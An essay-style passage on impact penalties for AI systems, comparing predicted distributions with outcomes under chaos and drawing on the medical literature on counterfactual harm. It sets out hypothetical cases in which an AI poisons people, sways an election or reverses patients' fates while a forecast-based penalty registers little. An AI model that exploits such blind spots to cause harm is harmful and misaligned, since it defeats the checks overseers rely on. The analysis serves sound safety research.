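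Yudkowsky objected with a story about an AI whose answer to a question makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Christiano accepted that the sneeze might be causally connected to the hurricane, but said it doesn't change the total probability of one, because many other random factors matter about as much as the sneeze. Another participant replied that this "background probability" only reflects people's ignorance, since physically the hurricane happens only if the person doesn't sneeze.

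That reply is correct for a predictor that knows the exact state of a deterministic world, because such a predictor gives every event a probability of 0 or 1 and nothing cancels. Christiano answered that the sneeze is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the other inputs, which he considered outlandish for any realistic chaotic system.

He also proposed a measure, the trace distance, which is the quantum counterpart of total variation distance and equals the largest difference in probability that any measurement could reveal. He suggested "tracing out" the inside of the AI's box, which means averaging over everything in it, and then comparing the outside world in the two cases. He wasn't very confident that the butterfly effect would disappear from complete states of the world, but he was surer that it would disappear from the probabilities of particular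 measurements.

He was right to make that distinction. In classical mechanics, two different states never merge into one, so the filaments from two separate drops of ink stay separate however long someone stirs. An observer who could check for any pattern could always tell which drop a filament came from. Total variation between the two distributions of *exact* states therefore never falls, and neither does trace distance in a closed quantum system. The water looks evenly grey only to an observer who can't make out the filaments. Armstrong and Levinstein needed coarse-graining to stop the AI's mere presence from saturating the penalty, and it is also necessary for chaotic effects to cancel through mixing.

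Total variation can't grow over time either, provided the same laws apply in both cases. Suppose an AI's circuits shift some physical quantity by a thousandth of its standard deviation, where the uncertainty about it follows a bell curve and nothing else differs between the two cases. The total variation is then about 0.0004. Chaos can amplify the shift until it moves hurricanes, but no later event can differ in probability by more than 0.0004. This second argument for Christiano's conclusion doesn't depend on mixing or coarse-graining. It works only for disturbances much smaller than the existing uncertainty, so it applies better to electrons in a circuit than to a lorry.

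### Enough time has to pass

The effects of larger disturbances cancel out only after mixing. On the dial, the interval is just 0.032 wide after five steps, so it can lie entirely inside or entirely outside the tornado zone. A flap that moves it from inside to outside reduces the probability of a tornado from 1 to 0.

How long an effect takes to cancel out depends on the system. Park gives a characteristic timescale of about 14 days for the weather and 5 seconds for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). If an AI opens a dam, the flood in the valley below is predictable for hours, so it shows up in a comparison of predictions. The evaporating floodwater's effect on next year's weather is unpredictable, so it doesn't. The time can also differ between variables in the same system. Lorenz noted that weekly average temperatures and weekly rainfall may be predictable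 further ahead than whole weather patterns, so an AI's effect on them could take longer to cancel out.

An action can also come too late to affect the outcome. In another of Park's examples, John sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability, because every possible way of sneezing or not sneezing leads to the same tornado. The ancient flap also leaves the forecast unchanged, but in that case countless small changes would have prevented the tornado, while in John's case none would.

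This makes the physicists' argument about real butterflies less important than it first seemed. Pielke and colleagues think friction wipes out the flap's disturbance. Lorenz suspected that it might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and that it might be unable to cross the equator from Brazil to Texas. If any of this is true, the flap has no effect on the tornado, but the long-range forecast is the same as it would be if the flap had an effect that nobody could foresee.

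### The uncertainty has to be smooth

On the dial, a starting interval 0.001 wide contains about 1,049 slivers that lead to a tornado at step 20, each less than a ten-millionth wide. An AI that could place the pointer in one of those slivers would make the tornado certain. The effects therefore cancel only if the probability doesn't rise and fall sharply enough to follow the pattern of slivers, though some starting positions can be more likely than others. Park traces this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, whose "method of arbitrary functions" explains why almost any smooth probability distribution over starting states leads to the same final odds.

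Ordinary actions easily meet this condition. To violate it, someone would need what Park calls "god-like abilities" to control the starting state, and equally extraordinary predictions to know which state to choose.

Cancellation can still be incomplete. Coins are a good test because Park classes them as only "quasi-chaotic". They are sensitive to how a person flips them, but only up to a point, and they don't mix. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people, who started each sequence of about 100 flips with a randomly chosen side up. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time. This is close to the 51% predicted by an earlier physical model, in which people give the coin a slight wobble that keeps the starting side facing up for more of the flight. The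 bias varied between people. One got the same side in 60.1% of 2,800 flips, while several had no detectable bias.

Christiano's claim about tomorrow's coin therefore needs a small exception. If an AI turns over a heads-up coin just before someone with the average bias flips it, the probability of heads falls from 0.5077 to 0.4923, a total variation of about 0.015. For the most biased person, the total variation would be about 0.20.

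Small leftover differences like this can add up. In 10,000 independent flips, we expect about 5,077 heads if every coin starts heads up and about 4,923 if every coin starts tails up. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.88, although each flip contributes almost nothing. An impact measure that monitors millions or billions of variables could likewise register a large total difference from effects that each cancel almost completely. The designer has to decide whether it should, since about half the flips land heads in both cases.

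### The system needs one long-run distribution

*The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of two compartments of gas separated by a partition. Once someone removes the partition, the separate pressures no longer help predict the future, but the average pressure still does. This is because mixing erases the details of how the gas began without changing the total amount of gas. An AI that pumps in more gas makes a lasting change to the distribution that the system settles into.

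Park points out that the atmosphere's long-run distribution shifts with the seasons and with the chemical composition of the air. For any given date, different starting states still converge on the same distribution, so the effects of the flap still cancel out. But an AI that released a huge quantity of carbon dioxide would change that distribution. The forecast for a particular day fifty years later would be warmer, even though nobody could predict the actual weather that day.

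Systems with more than one stable state can fail in a different way. *Does butterfly affect?*, a blog post by a complexity researcher, uses the example of supercooled water, which is still liquid below its freezing point. A single speck of dust can make the whole pot freeze, but the post argues that in a messy environment the speck hardly matters, because another would have arrived a moment later.

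Whether that's right depends on how long the water would otherwise have taken to freeze. Suppose specks arrive at random, once an hour on average. If an AI drops one in, the pot is frozen a minute later. If the AI had done nothing, the chance of that would have been 1.7%, so the total variation is 0.98. Five hours later the pot would almost certainly have frozen anyway, and the total variation has fallen to 0.007. But in a clean room where specks arrive once a century on average, it is still 0.90 after ten years. The effect fades because freezing was inevitable, not because of chaos. A commenter on the post similarly pointed out that the water is moving to a more stable state, while chaotic systems lack stability.

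The post applies the same reasoning to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, suggesting that something else would have triggered the First World War. If so, the assassination mostly affected when the war began. But if Europe might otherwise have stayed at peace, the assassination changed the forecast for decades.

Things that copy themselves are the most worrying exception. Suppose the sneeze contains a new virus, and each infected person infects two others on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. In the standard model of an early outbreak, a single case raises the probability of an epidemic from 0 to about 80%, even if nobody can predict who will fall ill. This effect doesn't cancel out, unlike the effects of the air that the sneeze moves. Once the virus is widespread, though, one more infectious sneeze makes little difference to the forecast.

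### Does the flap cause the tornado?

Philosophers' theories of causation differ on whether the butterfly's flap causes the tornado. On theories that require a cause to make its effect more probable, it doesn't. On David Lewis's theory, which defines causation by what would have happened without the cause, it does, as long as "very probably wouldn't have happened" counts as "wouldn't have happened". Park thinks there is no correct answer. People learned to use the word "cause" for things they could vary with predictable results, and in those cases both kinds of dependence are present. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which kind the word refers to when only one is present.

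Weinberger, Williams and Woodward argue in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* (2026) that causal reasoning relies on certain features of the world, and that our causal concepts are ill-suited to situations that lack them. Park builds on this view but, unlike Woodward, doesn't define causes solely by their usefulness for control.

*Does butterfly affect?* takes a firmer position, claiming that in the real world there is "no reasonable sense" in which a butterfly can cause a hurricane. It argues that we should compare the whole range of possible worlds where the butterfly flaps its wings with the range where it doesn't, and that the flap will typically affect this range no more than the constant background noise does. A commenter objected that the standard counterfactual test is to remove the butterfly and hold everything else fixed, and that by this test the butterfly can clearly be a cause.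 In *Chaos and cause*, Van Aken suggests that the answer depends on whether we take the perspective of physics or of human agency.

The post's argument shows that the flap doesn't change the forecast, which Park accepts. The conclusion that the flap isn't a cause follows only if causes have to change forecasts, which is the point in dispute.

Designers of an impact penalty have to choose which kind of dependence to penalize. The expected distance between outcomes penalizes counterfactual dependence, and the distance between predicted distributions penalizes probabilistic dependence. Park's discussion of control gives a reason to prefer the second. People can't use butterflies to bring about the weather they want, because their interventions "reshuffle an already shuffled deck". An AI that can't predict the result any better can't pursue a goal through such effects either. But a town hit by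 a tornado would very probably have escaped it if a butterfly had kept still, and a penalty based on predictions gives that fact no weight.

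## Which harms does a comparison of predictions miss?

Whether a penalty should ignore unforeseeable effects depends on the example. Armstrong and Levinstein use an election to argue that it should, but Arbital uses a poison to suggest that this could be dangerous.

### An election and a poison

In the election example, the AI serves apricots to one fickle voter, whose vote then decides the result in Alice's favor. Armstrong and Levinstein want this to count as low impact.

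An example with invented numbers shows how little impact a comparison of predictions can assign to the apricots. Suppose a million other people vote, each as likely to choose Alice as Bob, and the apricots raise the capricious voter's chance of choosing Alice from 50% to 52%. This voter decides the election only if the others tie, and the probability of that is about 0.0008. The apricots therefore raise Alice's chance of winning by 0.02 × 0.0008, or 0.000016, which is also the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the winner. The AI calculates its penalty before anyone votes, so the penalty stays the same even if the others do tie.

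If the AI serves apricots to all the voters, and they all respond in the same way, Alice can expect about 20,000 extra votes. Chance moves her total by only about 500 votes in a typical election, so she is practically certain to win. The total variation rises to 0.5, even though nobody can say which voters changed their minds.

Small effects on unknown people change a forecast if they all push in the same direction. This partly answers Arbital's question of whether an AI may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. How much the penalty rises depends on how the distance between forecasts is measured and which variables they cover.

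Suppose a poison gives each of 10 million people an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year, raising the expected number of deaths by 100. In a normal year, about 100,000 of them die. This number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent, unlikely events, with a standard deviation of about 316. The table compares the poisoning with the murder of one particular person, who would otherwise have had the average 1% chance of dying this year.

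| Measure | Poison | One murder |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance, in deaths | 100 | 0.99 |
| Total variation, yearly number of deaths | 0.13 | 0.0012 |
| Total variation, full list of who dies | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Largest change in any one person's risk | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| Largest change in the probability of an exact yearly number | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 |

The earth mover's distance gives the sensible answer of 100 for a hundred expected deaths, whether or not anyone can name the victims. This is because the unit of distance is one death. If the designer rescaled the toll to run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning all 10 million people die, the poison would score 0.00001.

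Total variation mostly misses the deaths from the poison because the number of deaths varies from year to year anyway. A value of 0.13 means that, starting from even odds, someone who saw only the year's total could guess correctly whether there had been a poisoning about 56% of the time. A full list of the dead wouldn't help, because everyone's risk is the same and the names give no information beyond the total. But a single murder stands out on the list, so total variation over names penalizes one murder about eight times as much as the poison.

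The penalties in the last two rows of the table do even worse. The poison barely raises a penalty that measures the change for each person separately and takes the largest. It also barely raises Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which is the largest change in the probability of any cell, if each cell is an exact number of deaths.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a measure based on detection. They argue that if no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. An AI's impact could similarly be measured by how much information about the future an ideal observer would need to tell that the AI had been on, with less information meaning greater impact. But treating undetectable effects as unimportant is dangerous, since the poison can kill a hundred people without leaving a clear mark on the death statistics.

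An observer with water samples would do much better. If the variables include the chemical's concentration in the rivers, total variation could be close to 1. But it would also be close to 1 for a harmless dye, so a high value can show that the AI released something without indicating how much the release matters.

Total variation also doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. Ten such poisons would raise the expected death toll by 1,000 and total variation to 0.89. A hundred would raise total variation to almost 1, its maximum, so further deaths would add almost nothing to it. The earth mover's distance would be 1,000 deaths for ten poisons and 10,000 for a hundred.

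Comparing outcomes instead of predictions wouldn't do much to deter the poisoning either. Suppose chaos has made the yearly death totals with and without the AI independent of each other. The two totals would then differ by about 357 on average even if the AI did something trivial. If the AI's poison killed a hundred more people, the average difference would be about 366, so the penalty would increase by only nine.

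Arbital's objection still holds if the predictor doesn't know that the chemical is toxic. In that case, its forecasts of deaths don't change, so no distance between them can reveal the harm.

### A treatment that reverses every fate

A comparison of predictions reveals the poison if the predictions account for its effects, because the poison raises the expected number of deaths. An action that kills some people and saves an equal number of others is harder to detect, because the expected number of deaths stays the same.

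In the extreme case, a drug saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have recovered. If a thousand patients take it for a disease that kills half the people who catch it, the drug changes every patient's fate, but the expected number of survivors is still 500. No trial could distinguish it from a useless drug.

The rest of the forecast doesn't change either. If each patient independently has an even chance of surviving without treatment, every list of survivors is equally likely. The treatment kills everyone who would have survived and saves everyone who would have died, which leaves every list equally likely. Total variation and the earth mover's distance are therefore both 0, even if the variables record whether each named patient survives. The expected distance between outcomes is the maximum, because the treatment changes the outcome for all thousand patients.

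Nobody here can tell the two kinds of patient apart, so giving them the same forecast isn't an error. A doctor who could tell them apart would make different forecasts for them.

### Separating harm from benefit

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a measure for cases like this. They start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Let Uₐ be how well off the person is after action a, and U₀ how well off they would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. The expected harm is

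h = E[ max(0, U₀ − Uₐ) ]

and the expected benefit b is the same with the two terms swapped. Taking the maximum with 0 stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

In a medical example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, but treatment 1 kills no one, while half the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

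They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility. In these examples, that is the change in the survival rate. Benefit *plus* harm is the share of patients whose fate changes, so the two sums correspond to the two ways of measuring impact:

| Action | Benefit | Harm | Change in survival rate (b − h) | Changed fates (b + h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
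| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fate-reversing treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A comparison of predicted survival uses only the chance that a treatment saves the patient minus the chance that it kills them, so it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. A comparison of outcomes uses the sum of those chances, so it penalizes saving a patient as much as killing one. Richens and colleagues penalize only the harm, h, by replacing the ordinary utility U with U − λh. The weight λ plays much the same role as μ in an impact penalty.

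They also consider objectives that average a score depending only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions on what the user wants, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make any such objective favour a "strictly harmful" action. An action is strictly harmful if another would have given the user at least as much expected utility with less harm. Retraining the system in the changed environment doesn't help.

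The theorem doesn't directly cover impact penalties, because a distance between two distributions isn't an average of this kind. However, treatments 1 and 2 show that a penalty based on survival forecasts can have the same blind spot.

The theorem shows that such objectives can miss counterfactual harm, but it does not show that more patients die as a result. If the objective is to maximize survival, the less harmful alternative can at best match the chosen action's survival rate, so someone who cares only about how many patients survive has no reason to object to the choice.

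But in practice, avoiding harm may mean giving up little of the benefit. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and measured harm relative to not taking the drug. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level reduced the expected harm by 90% but the drug's average effect by only 2%. The estimate of harm depends on the model's assumption that the same random influences would act on a patient at every dose, which can't be checked with the trial data.

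### The case for judging by forecasts alone

The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Treating everyone gives the most recoveries, but these figures are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients. If it harms 21%, it benefits 49%, so a doctor who weighted harm more than about 2.3 times as heavily as benefit would withhold the treatment, and only 21% of patients would recover.

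Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is a definite outcome for a patient under a treatment the patient never receives. They think the idea makes sense only if the present state of the universe completely determines its future. Even then, they argue, doctors have to act on the information they have, and it is pointless to imagine what they could do with more.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with interventionist harm. A treatment causes interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant known features do worse on average with it than without it. By this definition, the fate-reversing treatment harms nobody. They point out that medicine often works this way. Doctors may prescribe a new drug that does as well as the old one on average, even though some patients would have done better on the old one.

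They say they aren't promoting either definition, but warn that if policymakers try to minimize counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die". Nobody could check whether the policy had worked either, because patients almost never learn what would have happened to them otherwise.

Comparing forecasts can reveal more harm than it first appears to. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, invented an example of a drug that lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points in a trial. By adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take it, they showed that the drug kills 21% of men who would otherwise have lived. They concluded that only counterfactual reasoning could detect this.

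Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalysed the same data by asking which men would have chosen the drug. Among those who would, it lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points. Among the 30% who wouldn't, it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points, which accounts for the whole 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, given the same data, either both approaches find proof of harm or neither does. But for the fate-reversing treatment, neither can find proof from a trial alone.

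Another objection concerns consistency. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three imaginary options for tuberculosis. Their possible results run from 1, death, to 6, a full cure without side effects:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

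Strong antibiotics give at least half the patients a better result than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics give at least half a better result than strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore cycle through the three options indefinitely. The average result is 3.5 for every option, so a doctor who compared averages would see no reason to switch.

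Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that caring about counterfactuals can be consistent. They show that it satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice under risk if a person's preferences cover complete descriptions of what would happen under every option. The preferences can become circular when someone reduces them to preferences about actual results and compares the options two at a time.

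An impact penalty with a fixed baseline also avoids this problem, because it scores every action against the same world. A penalty with a baseline that changes at each step, such as stepwise inaction, is not guaranteed to avoid it.

Consistency doesn't make counterfactual harm easier to measure, because the harm still depends on how outcomes are paired. Any penalty that distinguishes the fate-reversing treatment from one that does nothing also depends on this pairing.

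### What separates the treatment from a butterfly?

A butterfly can also change who lives and who dies by altering which towns next year's tornadoes hit. The forecast still doesn't change, so a comparison of predictions counts no impact, which seems much more objectionable when lives are at stake.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) explain the difference with an example in *Russian roulette*. A player must fire a gun that has a 1/6 chance of killing them, but may switch to one with a 1/7 chance. If the two guns are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have lived. Anyone who gives a death caused by the switch twice the weight of a life saved would keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

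They then replace the guns with antidotes for a deadly snakebite. The current antidote fails for the one-sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails for the one-seventh with a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as before, but the patients whom the switch would kill now differ from the others even before treatment, so reluctance to switch is easier to understand.

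Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest averaging over chance for each person first, then comparing the two options, and only then averaging over people. In an impact penalty, this would mean measuring

E_T[ D( P(O | a, T), P(O | 0, T) ) ]

where T stands for a person's lasting traits, O for what happens to them, a for the action and 0 for the baseline. The penalty compares forecasts separately for each kind of person, then averages the distances according to how common each kind is. Nobody needs to know which kind a particular patient belongs to, but the predictor does need a model of how traits affect the result.

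If survival is the outcome, switching guns gets 1/42, or about 0.024, because the switch makes everyone slightly safer. Switching antidotes gets 11/42, or about 0.26, because it reverses the fate of everyone with exactly one of the two conditions. The fate-reversing treatment gets the maximum of 1 if a gene determines which patients it kills. The butterfly gets 0, as long as the victims have no trait that makes the flap raise their chance of being hit.

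The choice of T therefore determines where the measure lies between comparing predictions and comparing outcomes. If T is empty, the measure is an ordinary comparison of predictions. If T contains the exact state of a deterministic world and D is the earth mover's distance, the measure compares outcomes, so the butterfly's effects count again.

Gelman and Mikhaeil show that we can't choose T simply by including every fact that fixes someone's fate in advance. Suppose a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The numbers determine who leaves but are otherwise uninformative about the customers, so it could make sense to treat the losses as random. They argue that the right choice of T depends on why we care about harm.

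Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to average over chance first, and they show that, under mild conditions, doing so removes the special weight on harm that it was meant to preserve. They prefer to accept that the same numbers can justify different choices in different settings. Suppose 83% of arrested people would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and 86% would if the judge demanded cash bail. If each person's two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of people but causes it for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give extra weight to the harm the state causes, although a player choosing between two guns shouldn't give harm extra weight.

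The two cases also differ in practice. If a gene determines whom the treatment kills, a genetic test would let doctors treat only the patients who would otherwise die, and everyone would survive. No realistic test could do the same for the butterfly, because that would require an almost perfect description of the atmosphere. Dawid and Senn would presumably reply that this difference matters only once someone has the test.

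A designer may be able to catch many treatments of this kind without counterfactuals, because they often introduce a new cause of death. If the variables include the cause of death, the forecast without treatment is a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of dying from the disease. With the fate-reversing treatment, the 50% chance of death is from the drug instead. Including the cause of death therefore raises total variation from 0 to 0.5. For the butterfly, total variation remains 0 because the forecast number of tornado deaths doesn't change.

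Forecasting the cause of death also distinguishes the two treatments that Richens and colleagues describe. The forecast is that 20% of patients die from the disease under treatment 1, and 20% die from the treatment itself under treatment 2. The figure for treatment 2 overstates its harm, since half of the patients it kills would have died without it. Comparing causes of death also fails if a drug kills by making the original disease worse, because the forecast causes could then be identical with and without the drug.

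## Why does measured impact grow as an agent predicts better, and where does that growth stop?

A sneeze gets a penalty of zero when we compare predictions, because nobody can predict how it will change a storm's path. Someone who could predict this would give the sneeze a larger penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if an AI has trouble predicting an event A, perhaps because A is chaotic, then P(A | X) and P(A | ¬X) are likely to be closer together than they would otherwise be. They consider this helpful, since it separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But the two probabilities can also move apart as the AI gets better at predicting, even if it does exactly what it did before.

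### What extra information does to the distance

Let S be extra information about the world that the action doesn't affect, such as today's air pressure at a thousand places over the Atlantic. Write Pₐ|S and P₀|S for the forecasts with and without the action, once the predictor knows S. Then

D(Pₐ, P₀) ≤ E_S[ D(Pₐ|S, P₀|S) ]

The left side is the distance between two forecasts by a predictor that doesn't know S. The right side is the distance between its two forecasts after it learns S, averaged over the possible values of S. So, on average, extra information never reduces the measured impact of an action.

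This is because a predictor without S has to allow for all its possible values, so each of its forecasts is a weighted average of the forecasts it would make if it knew S. The weights are the same with and without the action, because the action doesn't affect S. For total variation, the action may make a given event, such as the storm hitting region 3, more likely for some values of S and less likely for others, and these changes partly cancel in the average. The gap between the two averaged forecasts therefore can't be more than the average of the gaps for each value of S.

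For the earth mover's distance, each value of S has a plan that moves the earth with the least work. Carrying out all these plans together, each scaled by the weight of its value of S, turns one blend into the other with the weighted average of the work in the separate plans. Another plan may take less work, because earth from one value of S can now fill a hole that belongs to another.

Distances with this property are called convex. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on information theory, convexity is equivalent, for any measure of the difference between distributions, to the rule that "conditioning increases divergence". In other words, mixing decreases divergence. *f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error* (2022) gives the inequality for f-divergences, a family that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.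 The earth mover's distance isn't in that family, so it needs the separate argument about plans.

The example of the coast with ten regions shows this growth. The sneeze still sends the storm somewhere unrelated to where it would have gone. Now suppose a predictor can tell, both with and without the sneeze, which part of the coast the storm will hit, but considers all the regions in that part equally likely.

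| What the predictor can foresee | Average total variation | Average earth mover's distance, in regions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Which half of the coast | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Which of five neighbouring pairs | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| The exact region | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The sneeze is the same in every row. The last row contains 0.9 and 3.3, the values calculated earlier for the sneeze using the expected distance between outcomes. They match because, in a deterministic world, a predictor that knows the exact state of everything gives all its probability to a single outcome. The earth mover's distance between two such predictions is the distance between their outcomes, d(Oₐ, O₀), since all the probability moves from one to the other. Averaging over the possible states gives E[ d(Oₐ, O₀) ], the expected distance between outcomes.

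The two measures are therefore the two ends of one scale, and a penalty's position on it depends on how much the predictor knows. A predictor that knows the exact state also knows how to pair the outcomes, so it no longer matters that no trial can reveal the pairing. The designer's choice of traits T had the same effect in the antidote example, but when an AI calculates the penalty from its own forecasts, the penalty's position changes whenever the AI learns something.

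Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define impact by detectability, using a predictor at the upper limit of ability. They wanted an idealized version of the AI's own predictor, with unlimited computing power, to give later events the same probability whether or not the AI had been on. This works if entropy really does erase the AI's effects. But they concede that an unbounded predictor with access to all the evidence might always detect the AI, however little the AI tried to do.

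### A hurricane with a million switches

How quickly the measured impact grows depends on the system. In the 2012 discussion about sneezes and hurricanes, Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as the XOR of a million yes-or-no events, so that it occurs if an odd number of them are true. If the AI controls one of these events, flipping it always changes whether the hurricane occurs, so the flip has an impact of 1 when impact is measured by comparing outcomes.

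For a comparison of predictions, suppose that the predictor has a guess about each of the other 999,999 events, and that each guess has an independent probability p of being wrong. Two wrong guesses cancel out, so the predictor is right about the hurricane whenever the number of wrong guesses is even. To find out how often that happens, give each correct guess a score of +1 and each wrong one −1, then multiply all the scores together. The product is +1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it's wrong. Each score averages (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and averages of independent scores multiply. With n events in total, the average product is therefore

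(1 − 2p)^(n−1)

This is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. It is also how much flipping the AI's event changes the predicted probability of a hurricane, so it equals the total variation distance between the two forecasts.

| Error probability p | Expected wrong guesses | Measured impact of one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
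| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.000000002 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.14 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly all the growth occurs as the expected number of wrong guesses falls from 10 to 0.1. Before that, the predictor can become a hundred times more accurate, from p = 0.01 to p = 10⁻⁴, while the impact of the flip stays practically zero. Someone who tested the penalty during that period would see no warning that the impact would later grow.

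The commenter wedrifid objected that Christiano was mathematically wrong to require nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events. A predictor only needs *some* information about every other event, and the events it knows least about matter most. The formula supports this, because its value is above zero whenever p is not one half. But if p is exactly one half for even one event, that event's score averages zero, and so does the whole product.

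Christiano replied that the flip's measured impact falls exponentially with the number of events that the predictor doesn't know almost perfectly. If a predictor knew all but a hundred events for certain, and could guess those hundred with 75% accuracy, the impact would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. He thought that distinguishing 2 to the power of minus a billion from zero was pedantic, unless a penalty treated zero specially. Both were right about the mathematics, but they disagreed about whether a superintelligent predictor could ever be accurate enough to reach the bottom of the table.

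Christiano pointed out that limited computing power can have the same effect as a lack of data, even in a deterministic world, and cited Yao's XOR lemma from complexity theory. Roughly, if computations of a certain size often get a single yes-or-no question wrong, then somewhat smaller computations can do barely better than a coin toss on the XOR of many independent questions of that kind. An AI could have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what they imply about the hurricane. A faster computer would move it down the table just as better instruments would.

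### Pushes in one direction

XOR is an extreme case, because flipping an event is as likely to prevent the hurricane as to cause it. Christiano thought his argument would also work for less extreme systems that were sensitive enough to many different inputs. But the close election between Alice and Bob shows why it doesn't work for every system.

Switching a vote from Bob to Alice can win Alice the election but can never lose it for her. Someone who knew how the million other people would vote would give the switch an impact of 1 if those votes were tied and 0 otherwise. The chance of a tie is about 0.0008, so the average impact is 0.0008, the same as a predictor would calculate if it knew nothing about the other votes. Information can't increase the average here because the switch has no opposing effects that could cancel out under uncertainty.

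The same is true of the poison that causes a hundred extra deaths, if we use the earth mover's distance. The poison only adds deaths, so the distance is 100 deaths for any predictor that knows the chemical's effects, however much it knows about who would have died anyway. But total variation would rise from 0.13 for a predictor with a typical year's uncertainty about deaths to almost 1 for one that knew exactly how many people would otherwise die, because even a single extra death would then be detectable.

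As an agent predicts better, some penalties grow by a larger factor than others. With the earth mover's distance, the penalty for the poison stays at 100 deaths while the penalty for a sneeze rises to match it.

### When a better predictor measures less

The inequality covers a fixed action. It doesn't apply to an AI that learns something and then does something else.

It also holds only on average, so learning a particular fact can lower the measured impact. Suppose an AI wants to drill a hole in a street and thinks there is a 30% chance of hitting a gas main and causing an explosion. If total variation is computed only over whether there is an explosion, the measured impact is 0.3. A survey of the street would raise the measured impact to 1 if it found a pipe and lower it to 0 if it didn't. The average is still 0.3, but there is a 70% chance that the survey would lower the measured impact.

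Correcting a false belief can also lower measured impact. An AI that is almost certain that a harmless dye is a deadly poison will penalize itself heavily for spilling any. Once it learns that the dye is harmless, it predicts better and measures less impact. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which weights each possible discovery by the probability the predictor gave it beforehand, so a discovery the AI considered very unlikely counts for little.

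Overconfidence, by contrast, inflates measured impact. In the hurricane model, p is the error rate the predictor assigns to its own guesses. If p is one in ten million, the measured impact is 0.82, even if the predictor's actual error rate is one in ten and it can't foresee the hurricane at all. A conventional weather model that runs only once from each starting state is overconfident because it predicts one future with the sneeze and one without, with no spread around either. Comparing those predictions is the same as comparing outcomes, so the sneeze gets a large penalty even though the model gives no information about next year's storms.

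### What does another week of foresight cost?

Suppose errors in a forecast double every T days. An error that starts ten times smaller needs about 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10, so a tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by about 3.3T days. With Lorenz's doubling time of three days for weather systems, that is ten days. Each further tenfold gain adds another ten days, without limit. But errors would double about 122 times in a year, so forecasting a year ahead would require initial errors some 4 × 10³⁶ times smaller than the quantity being forecast.

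A tiny disturbance can also have more measured impact when the predictor is more precise. If an AI's circuits shift some physical quantity by a thousandth of a standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes the predictor's uncertainty, the probability of any later event can't change by more than 0.0004. If the predictor becomes a thousand times more precise, the same shift is a whole standard deviation, and the limit rises to 0.38. Another tenfold improvement raises it to practically 1. If errors always grew at a steady rate, chaos would make prediction harder but never impossible.

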